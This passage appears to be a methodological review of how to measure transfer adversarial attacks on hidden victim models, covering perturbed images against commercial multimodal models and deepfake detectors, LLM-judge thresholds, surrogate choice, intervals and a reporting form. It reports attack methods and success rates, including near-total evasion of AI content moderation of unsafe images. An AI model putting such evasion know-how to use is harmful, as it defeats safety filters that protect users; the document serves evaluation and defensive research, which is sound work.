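| SimBA | 2.0% | 0.63 | 27% |
| SimBA-DCT | 1.3% | 0.73 | 82% |

AUC is the chance that the detector gives a random altered image a higher score than a random original, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. SimBA-DCT, a version of SimBA that adds wave patterns, was the hardest for people to notice but almost never survived compression. Square Attack images survived compression more often, but the detector caught 91% of them. If surviving compression and escaping the detector were independent, about 1.4% of Square Attack images would do both.

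The paper's conclusion says ECLIPSE succeeded after compression in 89% of cases, but 89% is the share of images for which the model's confidence in "dog" fell by less than 0.3. ECLIPSE stops as soon as that confidence passes 0.5, so after a drop of 0.3 the model could easily label the image "cat" again. The 18.7% in the table is the share for which confidence fell by less than 0.05. The paper does not report the share that the model still labelled "dog", which could be well above 18.7%.

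The columns also describe different images. Panebianco and colleagues allowed changes of 10% of the brightness range in the compression and detection tests but only 5% in the survey, and people would probably have noticed the larger changes more often. But the survey asked people to look for alterations, and a moderator checking for something else might miss more of them.

The effect of compression on attack success depends on how heavily the image is compressed and whether the attack accounts for it. *DRIFT* (August 2026) tested attacks on models that control robots at different JPEG quality settings. At a quality of 75 or more, the attack succeeded 75 to 100% of the time on two of four sets of tasks. At a quality of 50, its success rate was 2%, but this rose to 28.7% when the attack took compression into account while altering the image. Including a compression step in the surrogate can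 therefore strengthen an attack and make the attacker's forecast of its success more realistic.

Heavy compression can also harm the victim. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (August 2026) found that light compression slightly helped detectors of AI-generated images resist an attack, but the benefit disappeared as compression increased. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (April 2026) tested a single-step attack on a ResNet-50. The attack lowered the model's accuracy from 80% to 52% on ordinary images and from 66% to 33% on JPEG-compressed images. The drop was somewhat larger on the compressed images, but compression alone had already lowered accuracy by 14 points. The test applied the attack after compression, so it does not show what happens when a service compresses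 an already altered image.

### When the victim answers in text

Many commercial services now run multimodal models, which read images and answer in free text. Unlike a classifier's label, a description can partly match what the attacker wanted. Most experiments on these models use a targeted attack, in which the attacker slightly alters a source image so that the victim describes it as though it were a chosen target image. For example, a photo of a butterfly might be altered so that the victim describes a person asleep among cats.

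*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, March 2025, later at NeurIPS) tests an attack called M-Attack, which uses three versions of CLIP as surrogates. CLIP is a public model that turns images and captions into lists of numbers, which are close together when the content is similar. Because CLIP does not write descriptions, the attacker cannot observe a success on it and can only measure how close the altered image is to the target. The experiment therefore has no perceived success rate to compare with the result on the victim. The researchers sent every image to the victim, so the rates they report are potential rates.

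Li, Zhao and colleagues compared several ways of matching the two images. The method that brought the images closest together on the surrogates had the lowest success rate on the commercial models, so an attacker who chose a method by its surrogate score would have picked the least successful one.

The victim was asked to describe both the altered image and the target. A language model acting as judge then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.3 counted as a success. The judge was instructed to give scores of 0.3 to 0.5 to texts that are "related but not highly similar". If the target showed a child eating cake, a description of an empty party table might pass.

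They also labelled each target image with several keywords and counted how many of them the victim's description matched. The results for 100 images, all from early 2025, were:

| Victim | Similarity above 0.3 | At least one keyword | More than half | All keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 82% | 54% | 13% |
| GPT-4.5 | 95% | 82% | 53% | 15% |
| o1 | 94% | 83% | 67% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78% | 75% | 53% | 11% |
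| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37% | 30% | 16% | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 31% | 18% | 3% |

The paper's title claims a success rate of over 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. That is correct under the looser definition, but the rates on these models fell to 13 to 20% when the description had to match every keyword. The Claude 3.5 figure is also slightly higher because the researchers tuned the attack on the victim, using a different step size that worked better on that model. With the usual step size, the rate was 26%.

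The 100 images may have been easier than average. In a larger test on 1,000 images at the same threshold, the attack succeeded 87% of the time on GPT-4o and 19% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### How the judge's threshold changes the rate

An October 2026 paper by Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, tested newer models at several thresholds. Their attack, VISTA, has one version that never queries the victim while preparing an image and another that sends it 121 queries per image. The table compares the querying version, on 100 image pairs, with the 1,000-image test of M-Attack, which used no queries:

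| Attack and victim | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack, GPT-4o | 87% | 61% | 40% | 23% |
| M-Attack, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76% | 44% | 28% | 15% |
| M-Attack, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19% | 6% | 3% | 2% |
| VISTA with queries, GPT-5 | 97% | 69% | 45% | 28% |
| VISTA with queries, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 85% | 59% | 40% | 29% |
| VISTA with queries, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 31% | 11% | 7% |

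Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 removes between a quarter and nearly three quarters of the successes. It can also change which attack looks better. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older method called AnyAttack had a higher success rate than M-Attack at a threshold of 0.3 (21% versus 19%), but a lower one at 0.5 (4.6% versus 5.5%).

The success rate may even depend on whether a score of exactly 0.3 counts as a success. Li, Zhao and colleagues describe counting scores above 0.3, while Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy describe counting scores of at least 0.3. M-Attack's success rates are identical at thresholds of 0.4 and 0.5, and again at 0.6 and 0.7, which suggests that the judge used only a few round values. About a quarter of M-Attack's scores for GPT-4o lay between 0.3 and 0.4. If most of those were exactly 0.3, the first rule would give a much lower success rate than the second.

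Some evidence suggests that 0.3 is a reasonable threshold. Three people who did not know the judge's decisions assessed 300 responses to images from the version of VISTA without queries. Their majority verdict agreed with the judge's 94% of the time, and they counted 77.7% of the attempts as successes, compared with the judge's 79.3%. Weak attacks in the same experiment scored only 2 to 6% on GPT-5, so the judge rarely accepted unrelated descriptions. Rewording the request for a description changed the rates by at most three points.

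The human check supports the judge only on whether a response matched the target's meaning. The human reviewers accepted 62% of the responses from Claude Sonnet 4.6, although only 24% matched two or more of the three keywords. A response can convey the target's general subject and still miss most of what an attacker needs. The success rate at 0.3 could be useful to an attacker who wants a model to mistake one kind of scene for another, but an attacker who needs a particular detail in the answer should expect far less success.

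A text answer can also reveal the attack. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which the source image was a toy fire engine and the target image showed geese on water. Gemini 3.1 mentioned a duck but called the picture a "surreal, composite image". The mention of a bird may raise a similarity score, but a person reading the answer would suspect that something was wrong with the image.

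### Newer models and changing versions

A study that Nie and colleagues published in September 2026 tested a new attack, O-Attack, and six older ones on 10 leading commercial models and 14 other widely used models. O-Attack used the same three CLIP surrogates as M-Attack and did not query the victims. The main test used 1,000 image pairs and counted a similarity score above 0.5 as a success. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, May 2026) had used the same success criterion.

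O-Attack succeeded 77% of the time on average against the 10 leading models, with rates of 77% on GPT-5.4, 82% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 81% on a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Its lowest rate among those 10 was 62%, on MiMo V2.5, and its lowest among all 24 models was 49%, on Seed 2.0. A stricter threshold again lowered the rates. On 19 of the models, tested at thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, O-Attack did better than one older method, FOA-Attack, over most of the range, but at the strictest thresholds many of the rates for both attacks were close to zero.

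Some of the other tests did not depend on a similarity score. The attack reduced six commercial models' average accuracy on questions about images from 61% to 16%. In a content moderation test, it reduced the share of unsafe images detected from 76% to 9% for GPT-5.5 and from 66% to 1% for Claude Opus 4.8. The two models already missed 24% and 34% of the unsafe images without an attack, so the attack did not cause every later miss. The drops are still very large, and they show that lenient judging alone does not explain the high success rates on commercial models.

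Nie and colleagues also ran M-Attack again, which gives a rough view of how one attack fares as companies replace their models. Both studies used 1,000 images, the same perturbation budget and a threshold of 0.5:

| Company | Model tested in 2025 | Success | Model tested in 2026 | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 61% | GPT-5.4 | 29% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44% | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite preview | 38% |
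| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43% |

The attack's success rate fell by more than half on OpenAI's model and rose about eightfold on Anthropic's. The comparison is inexact because the target images and possibly the judge differed, but it doesn't support the assumption that newer models are always harder to fool. An attacker or evaluator relying on the 2025 results would have ranked Anthropic's model as by far the hardest of the three to fool, but by 2026 it was the easiest for this attack.

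Nie and colleagues warn against treating results for one model version or access point as measurements of other versions in the same family. They list each model's exact identifier, which matters because short names can hide large differences. For example, their main results refer to "Gemini 3.1", but the list shows that this was the preview of Flash-Lite. Mistakes are still possible with such a list, as the results table names Grok 4.3 where the list gives Grok 4.1 Fast.

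A service's answers may change even if the model's name stays the same, because the provider can update the service or its settings can differ. For example, O-Attack succeeded 64% of the time on GPT-5.5 when the model did no reasoning before answering and 70% when it used a high level of reasoning. An attacker who can test only on a surrogate would not notice an update to the victim, because the unchanged surrogate would give the same result as before.

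Two studies published a month apart report sharply different success rates even for the same model version, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Nie and colleagues found that M-Attack fooled it 43% of the time. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy reported 9% for the same attack and perturbation budget, although their threshold of 0.3 should have made success easier. They tested only 100 pairs, but their 95% confidence interval of 5 to 16% is far too narrow for chance to explain the difference.

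The choice of image pairs may have contributed. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (October 2026) found that source and target images were more similar in successful attempts than in failed ones on all 12 models it covered. But the differences were small and seem unlikely to explain a 34-point gap. The judge, the access point, the implementation of the attack or an unannounced update could also be responsible. Testing one saved set of altered images through both access points on the same day, with the same judge, would help separate these explanations.

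## How should results be reported when the victim is hidden?

The claims an evaluator can make about a hidden victim depend on whether anyone will run the crafted inputs on it. Some evaluators can access the victim once, after they finish crafting their inputs. Others hand their inputs to an organisation that holds the victim and reports only totals. The rest never get a result from the victim and have to estimate one from other models.

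### Opening the victim once

An evaluator who can test the victim has to stop its answers from influencing the attack. The way to do this is to settle every choice beforehand and then test once. Korgialas, Lee and colleagues followed this rule in *ARMOR++* (July 2026), which tests the successor to their ARMOR attack on deepfake detectors. Their protocol works as follows:

1. They train three convolutional networks as surrogates and two transformers as victims, and keep the victims out of the crafting.
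2. They craft several versions of each fake image, using only the surrogates to adjust the attack.
3. They discard any version that exceeds the perturbation budget or looks too different from the original, then select the one that the surrogates most confidently label real. A written rule settles ties.
4. They run the selected version on the victim and record the result. Nobody goes back to pick another version.

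ARMOR++ fooled the surrogates on all 713 fake images and a vision transformer on 316 of them (44.3%). AutoAttack-PGD, an established attack, also fooled the surrogates on every image but fooled the transformer on only 19.6%.

The paper also gives the transfer rate, so readers can calculate the actual rate. The TI-FGSM attack had a perceived rate of 91.4% and a transfer rate of 16.5%, which multiply to an actual rate of 15.1%. Its potential rate was also 15.1%, so an attacker would have lost almost nothing by discarding the inputs that failed on the surrogates. An input counts here as a surrogate success if it fools any of the three surrogates. TI-FGSM fooled one of the surrogates with only 70% of inputs, so its perceived rate would have been at most 70% if an input had to fool all three. Anyone who uses several surrogates should state which rule they applied.

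Researchers may already know a victim well even if they test each input on it only once. Korgialas and colleagues had attacked the same type of transformer in the ARMOR study, on a matching set of images, and they also tested 11 altered versions of ARMOR++ on it. If those results influenced the final design, 44.3% somewhat overestimates how often the attack would fool a victim they had never tested. The bias is probably small, because ARMOR++ also had a 40.8% success rate against the other transformer, which the ARMOR study had not used.

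The original ARMOR used the victim's confidence when blending its attacks and fooled the transformer 39.6% of the time. Korgialas and colleagues reran it without that feedback and again report 39.6%. If this is right, the feedback made no difference, which removes the main doubt about the earlier result. But the new figure needs checking, because a variant with an extra surrogate also scored exactly 39.6%, with identical image-similarity figures, and different methods rarely agree so closely. The results for individual images, which the researchers plan to release, could show whether the figure is correct.

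Evaluators who have already looked at their test results can partly make up for it by testing again on new data. *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets* (2026), a study of how numbers leak across linked prompts to language models, discloses that its researchers ran some attackers on the test data several times during development. They then froze the attacker and confirmed the main result on 60 newly drawn simulated firms. For attackers built on language models, they fixed the success criterion in advance and tested once, and they disclosed a planned measurement they had not run. An evasion study could do the same, but if the researchers had tuned the attack on the victim, they would also need a new victim.

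### Sealed inputs and totals

A competition can deny attackers all access to the victims. In a 2026 deepfake task run by ImageCLEF, a series of image-analysis competitions, teams had to submit their fake face images by 3 April. The task of detecting them opened on 7 April, and the detectors that teams entered in it served as the victims. The organisers also tested the images on their own detectors. All 11 entries evaded the participants' detectors less often than the organisers'.

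*Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (Kim, Kim and Woo, 2026) describes one of those entries. The entry's images evaded the organisers' detectors 90.2% of the time and the participants' detectors 57.6% of the time.

Even the lower figure may overstate what the attack achieved. According to ImageCLEF's results, the participants' 22 detectors missed an average of 40% of the organisers' own baseline deepfakes, and one missed 98%. Many of the team's images might have passed such detectors without an attack. Subtracting 40 points wouldn't correct for this, because the baseline images came from other generators, and the published totals don't separate errors the attack caused from those the detectors would have made anyway. One team is also listed with an evasion rate of zero against the participants' detectors. Since one of those detectors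 labelled 94% of all participants' deepfakes real, the zero probably stands for a missing test. A results table should mark untested entries differently from failures.

A single combined score is even less informative. For the 2026 ACM Multimedia challenge *2nd Adversarial Attacks on Deepfake Detectors*, the organisers released 1,600 fake images and two of their eight classifiers. They scored one submission per team on six classifiers, after compressing the images and processing them as social media sites do. The design suits a hidden victim well, but the published score mixes attack success with image quality, so readers can't tell from the winning score of 5,561.78 how often the images fooled the classifiers.

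The holder of a hidden victim model can report all three success rates without revealing any individual result. The evaluator marks in advance which inputs passed the surrogate test. The holder then returns the number of successes against the victim among the inputs that passed and the number among those that failed. If the holder also runs the unaltered originals, it can leave out inputs whose originals the victim already got wrong.

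Totals hide individual results only if the evaluator cannot submit repeatedly. Someone who submits a batch twice, leaving out one input the second time, can learn that input's result from the difference between the two totals. *ASVspoof 5* (2024), which describes a competition to detect fake speech, reports that teams could submit up to four times a day on part of the test data before submitting once on the whole set. The final score therefore covered some data that teams had practised on. Using separate data for the final round would have avoided this.

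### Estimating success when nobody can test the victim

An evaluator with several surrogates can use each in turn as a mock victim, crafting and tuning the attack on the others and then testing it once on the mock victim. This gives perceived, actual and potential rates for each surrogate.

Suppose five surrogates give potential rates of 22%, 31%, 38%, 47% and 64%. The evaluator should report all five. The median of 38% estimates success on models like these, so it is informative about the victim only if the victim resembles them.

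Even then, the range is a loose guide. If the victim were one more random draw from the population that produced the five surrogates, its rate would be equally likely to take any of six places in the ranking. It would fall below 22% about one time in six and above 64% about one time in six. In general, the range from K surrogates contains the victim's rate with probability of roughly

(K − 1) / (K + 1),

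which is 67% for five surrogates and reaches 95% only with 39. (The calculation ignores the fact that the final attack can use all K surrogates, while each trial uses one fewer.)

Leaving out one model at a time is too easy a test if a closely related model stays in the crafting set, so the evaluator should also leave out whole groups, such as all the transformers or all the models with the same pretraining. Katzir and Elovici found that two surrogates differing only in their random starting weights produced noticeably different transfer, but such surrogates do not cover the differences between groups. The collection should include models with and without defences, since Fenaux and colleagues found that a mismatch in defences can hide much of the threat.

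The ImageCLEF entry shows that an estimate from held-out models can be far off. Kim and colleagues crafted their images on 12 detectors and tested them on five other groups of detectors, which the images evaded 89 to 100% of the time. The total against the organisers' detectors was 90.2%, within that range, but the total against the participants' detectors was 57.6%, more than 30 points below it. The team suggests that the organisers' detectors probably had architectures related to the 12, while the participants' were unknown. Cropping may also have contributed, because the attack lost much of its effect on some detectors when the system first cropped the image to the face.

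One of the five groups was not fully held out either. The paper lists a detector called UCF as used only for checking, but it also describes a second round of crafting that recovered 31 images for UCF and another detector. UCF's 100% evasion rate is therefore not independent evidence of transfer.

### When the victim is one's own model

A defender knows the victim but not which surrogate an attacker will use, so the defender has to keep the victim fixed and vary the surrogates. *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition for defenders that used only one surrogate. The organisers crafted attacks on ArcFace, a public face recognition model, and excluded that model from the evaluation. They gave teams examples of ten attacks, then tested the teams' systems on a private set made with four attacks, three of which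 were not among the ten. They did not disclose the attack settings.

Keeping the final attacks secret stopped teams from fitting their defences to them. But two of the four attacks corrupted pixel values directly or drew a grid over the face, so they did not need a surrogate. The other two show how well the systems resist an attacker who uses ArcFace as the surrogate, but a different surrogate might have worked better.

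Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, propose that defenders choose surrogates by how similar they are to the victim. Their measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two models respond internally to the same inputs. For each model, the defender builds a table of how similar its internal activations are for every pair of inputs. If the tables are K and L, then

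CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L)),

where HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, measures how strongly two tables vary together. A score near 1 means that the models treat the same inputs as alike, and a score near 0 means that their patterns are unrelated.

The defender would test with at least three surrogates, preferably five or more, including one similar to the victim and one dissimilar. Cox and Bunzel suggest a similarity score of at least about 0.55 for a similar surrogate and at most about 0.35 for a dissimilar one, because most convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57 against one another. They expect similar surrogates to share more weaknesses with the victim, and hope dissimilar ones will expose weaknesses that the similar ones miss.

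The proposal cites earlier work in which CKA helped estimate attack success, but it reports no experiments, so it is unknown whether the combination works. Its diagram shows dissimilar models sharing fewer weaknesses with the victim. Attacks from such models might therefore mostly fail, which would lower the average success rate without uncovering anything new. Two surrogates that are both unlike the victim may also be very similar to each other. The thresholds come from convolutional networks and may not suit other architectures. The proposal also mentions using regression to turn the results into a risk estimate, but gives no formula and does not say how likely an attacker is to choose each surrogate.

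A defender can test the central assumption by measuring CKA and attack success for every surrogate and checking whether the two increase together. An attacker facing a hidden victim can't use the method, because it requires the victim's internal activations.

### How precise is a success rate?

A success rate from a limited number of attempts needs an interval. The Wilson interval works well even when the rate is close to 0 or 100%. For a success rate p in n attempts, its 95% limits are

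[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

If an attack succeeds 19 times in 100 attempts, the interval runs from 12.5% to 27.8%. Four times as many attempts at the same rate would narrow it to between 15.5% and 23.1%, about half the width.

An attack that fails in all 100 attempts may still have a true success rate near 3%, because at that rate all 100 would fail about 5% of the time. A criminal who sends 10,000 files at that rate would get about 300 through. As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible rate after n failures and no successes is about 3/n.

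The transfer rate is less precise than the others because it is calculated only from the inputs that passed the surrogate test. If 20 of 100 inputs pass and 10 of those fool the victim, the transfer rate is 50%, with an interval from 30% to 70%.

The Wilson formula also assumes independent attempts. In the face recognition challenge, Tremoço and colleagues applied four attacks to each of 11,000 pairs of images, for a total of 44,000 evasion attempts. Attempts on the same pair tend to succeed or fail together, so the data contain less information than 44,000 attempts on separate pairs would.

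Korgialas and colleagues ran each attack three times per image but based their intervals on 713 images, not 2,139 runs. They counted an image as a success if at least two of the three runs fooled the victim, so their success rate is not quite the chance that a single run succeeds. *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets* uses a more general method, which repeatedly draws random samples of firms, keeps each firm's results together, and calculates the interval from the variation between samples. An evaluator can do the same with images, keeping all versions of each image together.

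### Many inputs cannot replace many victims

A narrow interval for one victim is of little use for predicting the success rate on another. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested M-Attack on 100 image pairs per victim. It succeeded 96% of the time on GPT-5, 81% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 9% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. On five open models, the rates ranged from 39% to 69%. Someone who had tested only GPT-5 would have reported an interval of 90 to 98%. Testing more images would have narrowed that interval but would not have shown how low the rate was on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

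Pooling the eight victims gives 460 successes in 800 attempts, or 57.5%, with a Wilson interval of 54 to 61%. That looks precise, but five of the eight victims have rates at least 8 points outside it. The interval leaves out the differences between victims. If an evaluator tests V victims with n inputs each, the typical error in the average rate is about

√(τ²/V + σ²/(Vn)),

where τ is the spread of true rates between victims and σ is the spread of individual results within a victim. More inputs reduce only the second term. In the M-Attack results, τ is about 26 percentage points and σ about 43, which gives these errors:

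| Test | Typical error in the average over victims |
|---|---|
| 1 victim, 100 inputs | 26 points |
| 1 victim, 10,000 inputs | 26 points |
| 8 victims, 12 or 13 inputs each | 10 points |
| 8 victims, 100 inputs each | 9 points |

About 100 tests spread over eight victims therefore give a better estimate of the average success rate across victims than 10,000 tests on one. This calculation assumes that results on different inputs are independent and treats the eight models as a random sample, which they are not. A forecast for another victim would be much less certain. With these eight results, a standard 95% prediction interval runs from 0 to 100%.

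### Comparing results in pairs

The surrogate and the victim receive the same inputs, so the evaluator should compare their results input by input. Suppose 60 of 100 inputs fool the surrogate and 45 fool the victim. If these were two unrelated samples, the 15-point difference would have a 95% interval of about 1 to 29 points. But suppose 40 inputs fooled both models, 20 fooled only the surrogate and 5 fooled only the victim. Writing b for the 20 and c for the 5, the difference is (b − c)/N and its standard error is

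√(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N.

The interval narrows to about 6 to 24 points because inputs where the two models agree don't contribute to the difference. The paired counts also give the actual rate, 40%. From the two totals alone, we could only tell that it was between 5% and 45%.

Pairing can also reveal a difference between two attacks on the same victim when their intervals overlap, as they do for ARMOR (36 to 43%) and ARMOR++ (41 to 48%). ARMOR++ alone succeeded on 74 images, and ARMOR alone succeeded on 40. By McNemar's test, a split at least this uneven would occur only about twice in 1,000 studies if both outcomes were equally likely.

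### A reporting form

The form below covers an invented study of a malware detector whose owner let the evaluator test it once. All intervals are 95% Wilson intervals.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Access | No queries during crafting; one test after the evaluator had fixed all inputs and rules |
| Surrogates | Five detectors trained on the evaluator's own files, two with adversarial training; an attempt passes if it fools all five |
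| Forecast before the test | Potential rates of 22%, 31%, 38%, 47% and 64% when leaving out each surrogate in turn |
| Budget and goal | At most 5% added to the file's size; the altered file still runs; the label must become "benign" |
| Tries | One version of each file |
| Victim | One detector, version 4.2, with one false alarm per 1,000 benign files |
| Denominator | 190 files that the victim and all surrogates flagged before the attack; the victim had already missed 10 of the original 200 |
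| Counts | Fooled both 57; surrogates only 95; victim only 9; neither 29 |
| Perceived rate | 152/190 = 80.0% (73.7–85.1%) |
| Actual rate | 57/190 = 30.0% (23.9–36.9%) |
| Potential rate | 66/190 = 34.7% (28.3–41.7%) |

The counts give a transfer rate of 57/152 (37.5%) and a paired difference between perceived and potential success of 45 percentage points (interval 37 to 54).

The access entry should state whether the attacker can query the victim, what the answers contain, how much data the attacker has, and how closely that data resembles the victim's. Suya and colleagues use these criteria to classify attackers. If the attacker sends only the most promising inputs, the form should also include transferability at k, which Levy and colleagues proposed. If the victim answers in text, the form should name the judge and its threshold.

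The budget entry should give the largest change that any input received. The ARMOR++ paper sets a general budget of 8/255, but its settings allow up to 16/255 when progress on the surrogates stalls.

Most of the form takes little extra work to fill in. The evaluator already knows the access, surrogates, budget, number of tries and victim's version, and only has to write them down. Saving each input's result on both models provides the four counts without crafting more adversarial examples. The evaluator can then calculate the three rates and their intervals from those counts. Running the unaltered originals takes one more pass through each model.

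Leaving out each surrogate in turn adds computing costs because the evaluator has to craft the inputs again each time. For ARMOR++, an unusually compute-intensive attack, 4,218 runs took about 118 hours of GPU time, including the language models. Leaving out each of its three surrogates on 100 images would take 300 runs, or roughly 8 hours, compared with about 540 hours for the whole study. Additional victims can also be expensive, especially if the evaluator has to train them or pay for access. An evaluator who cannot afford the full design should reduce the number of inputs per victim before reducing the number of victims.
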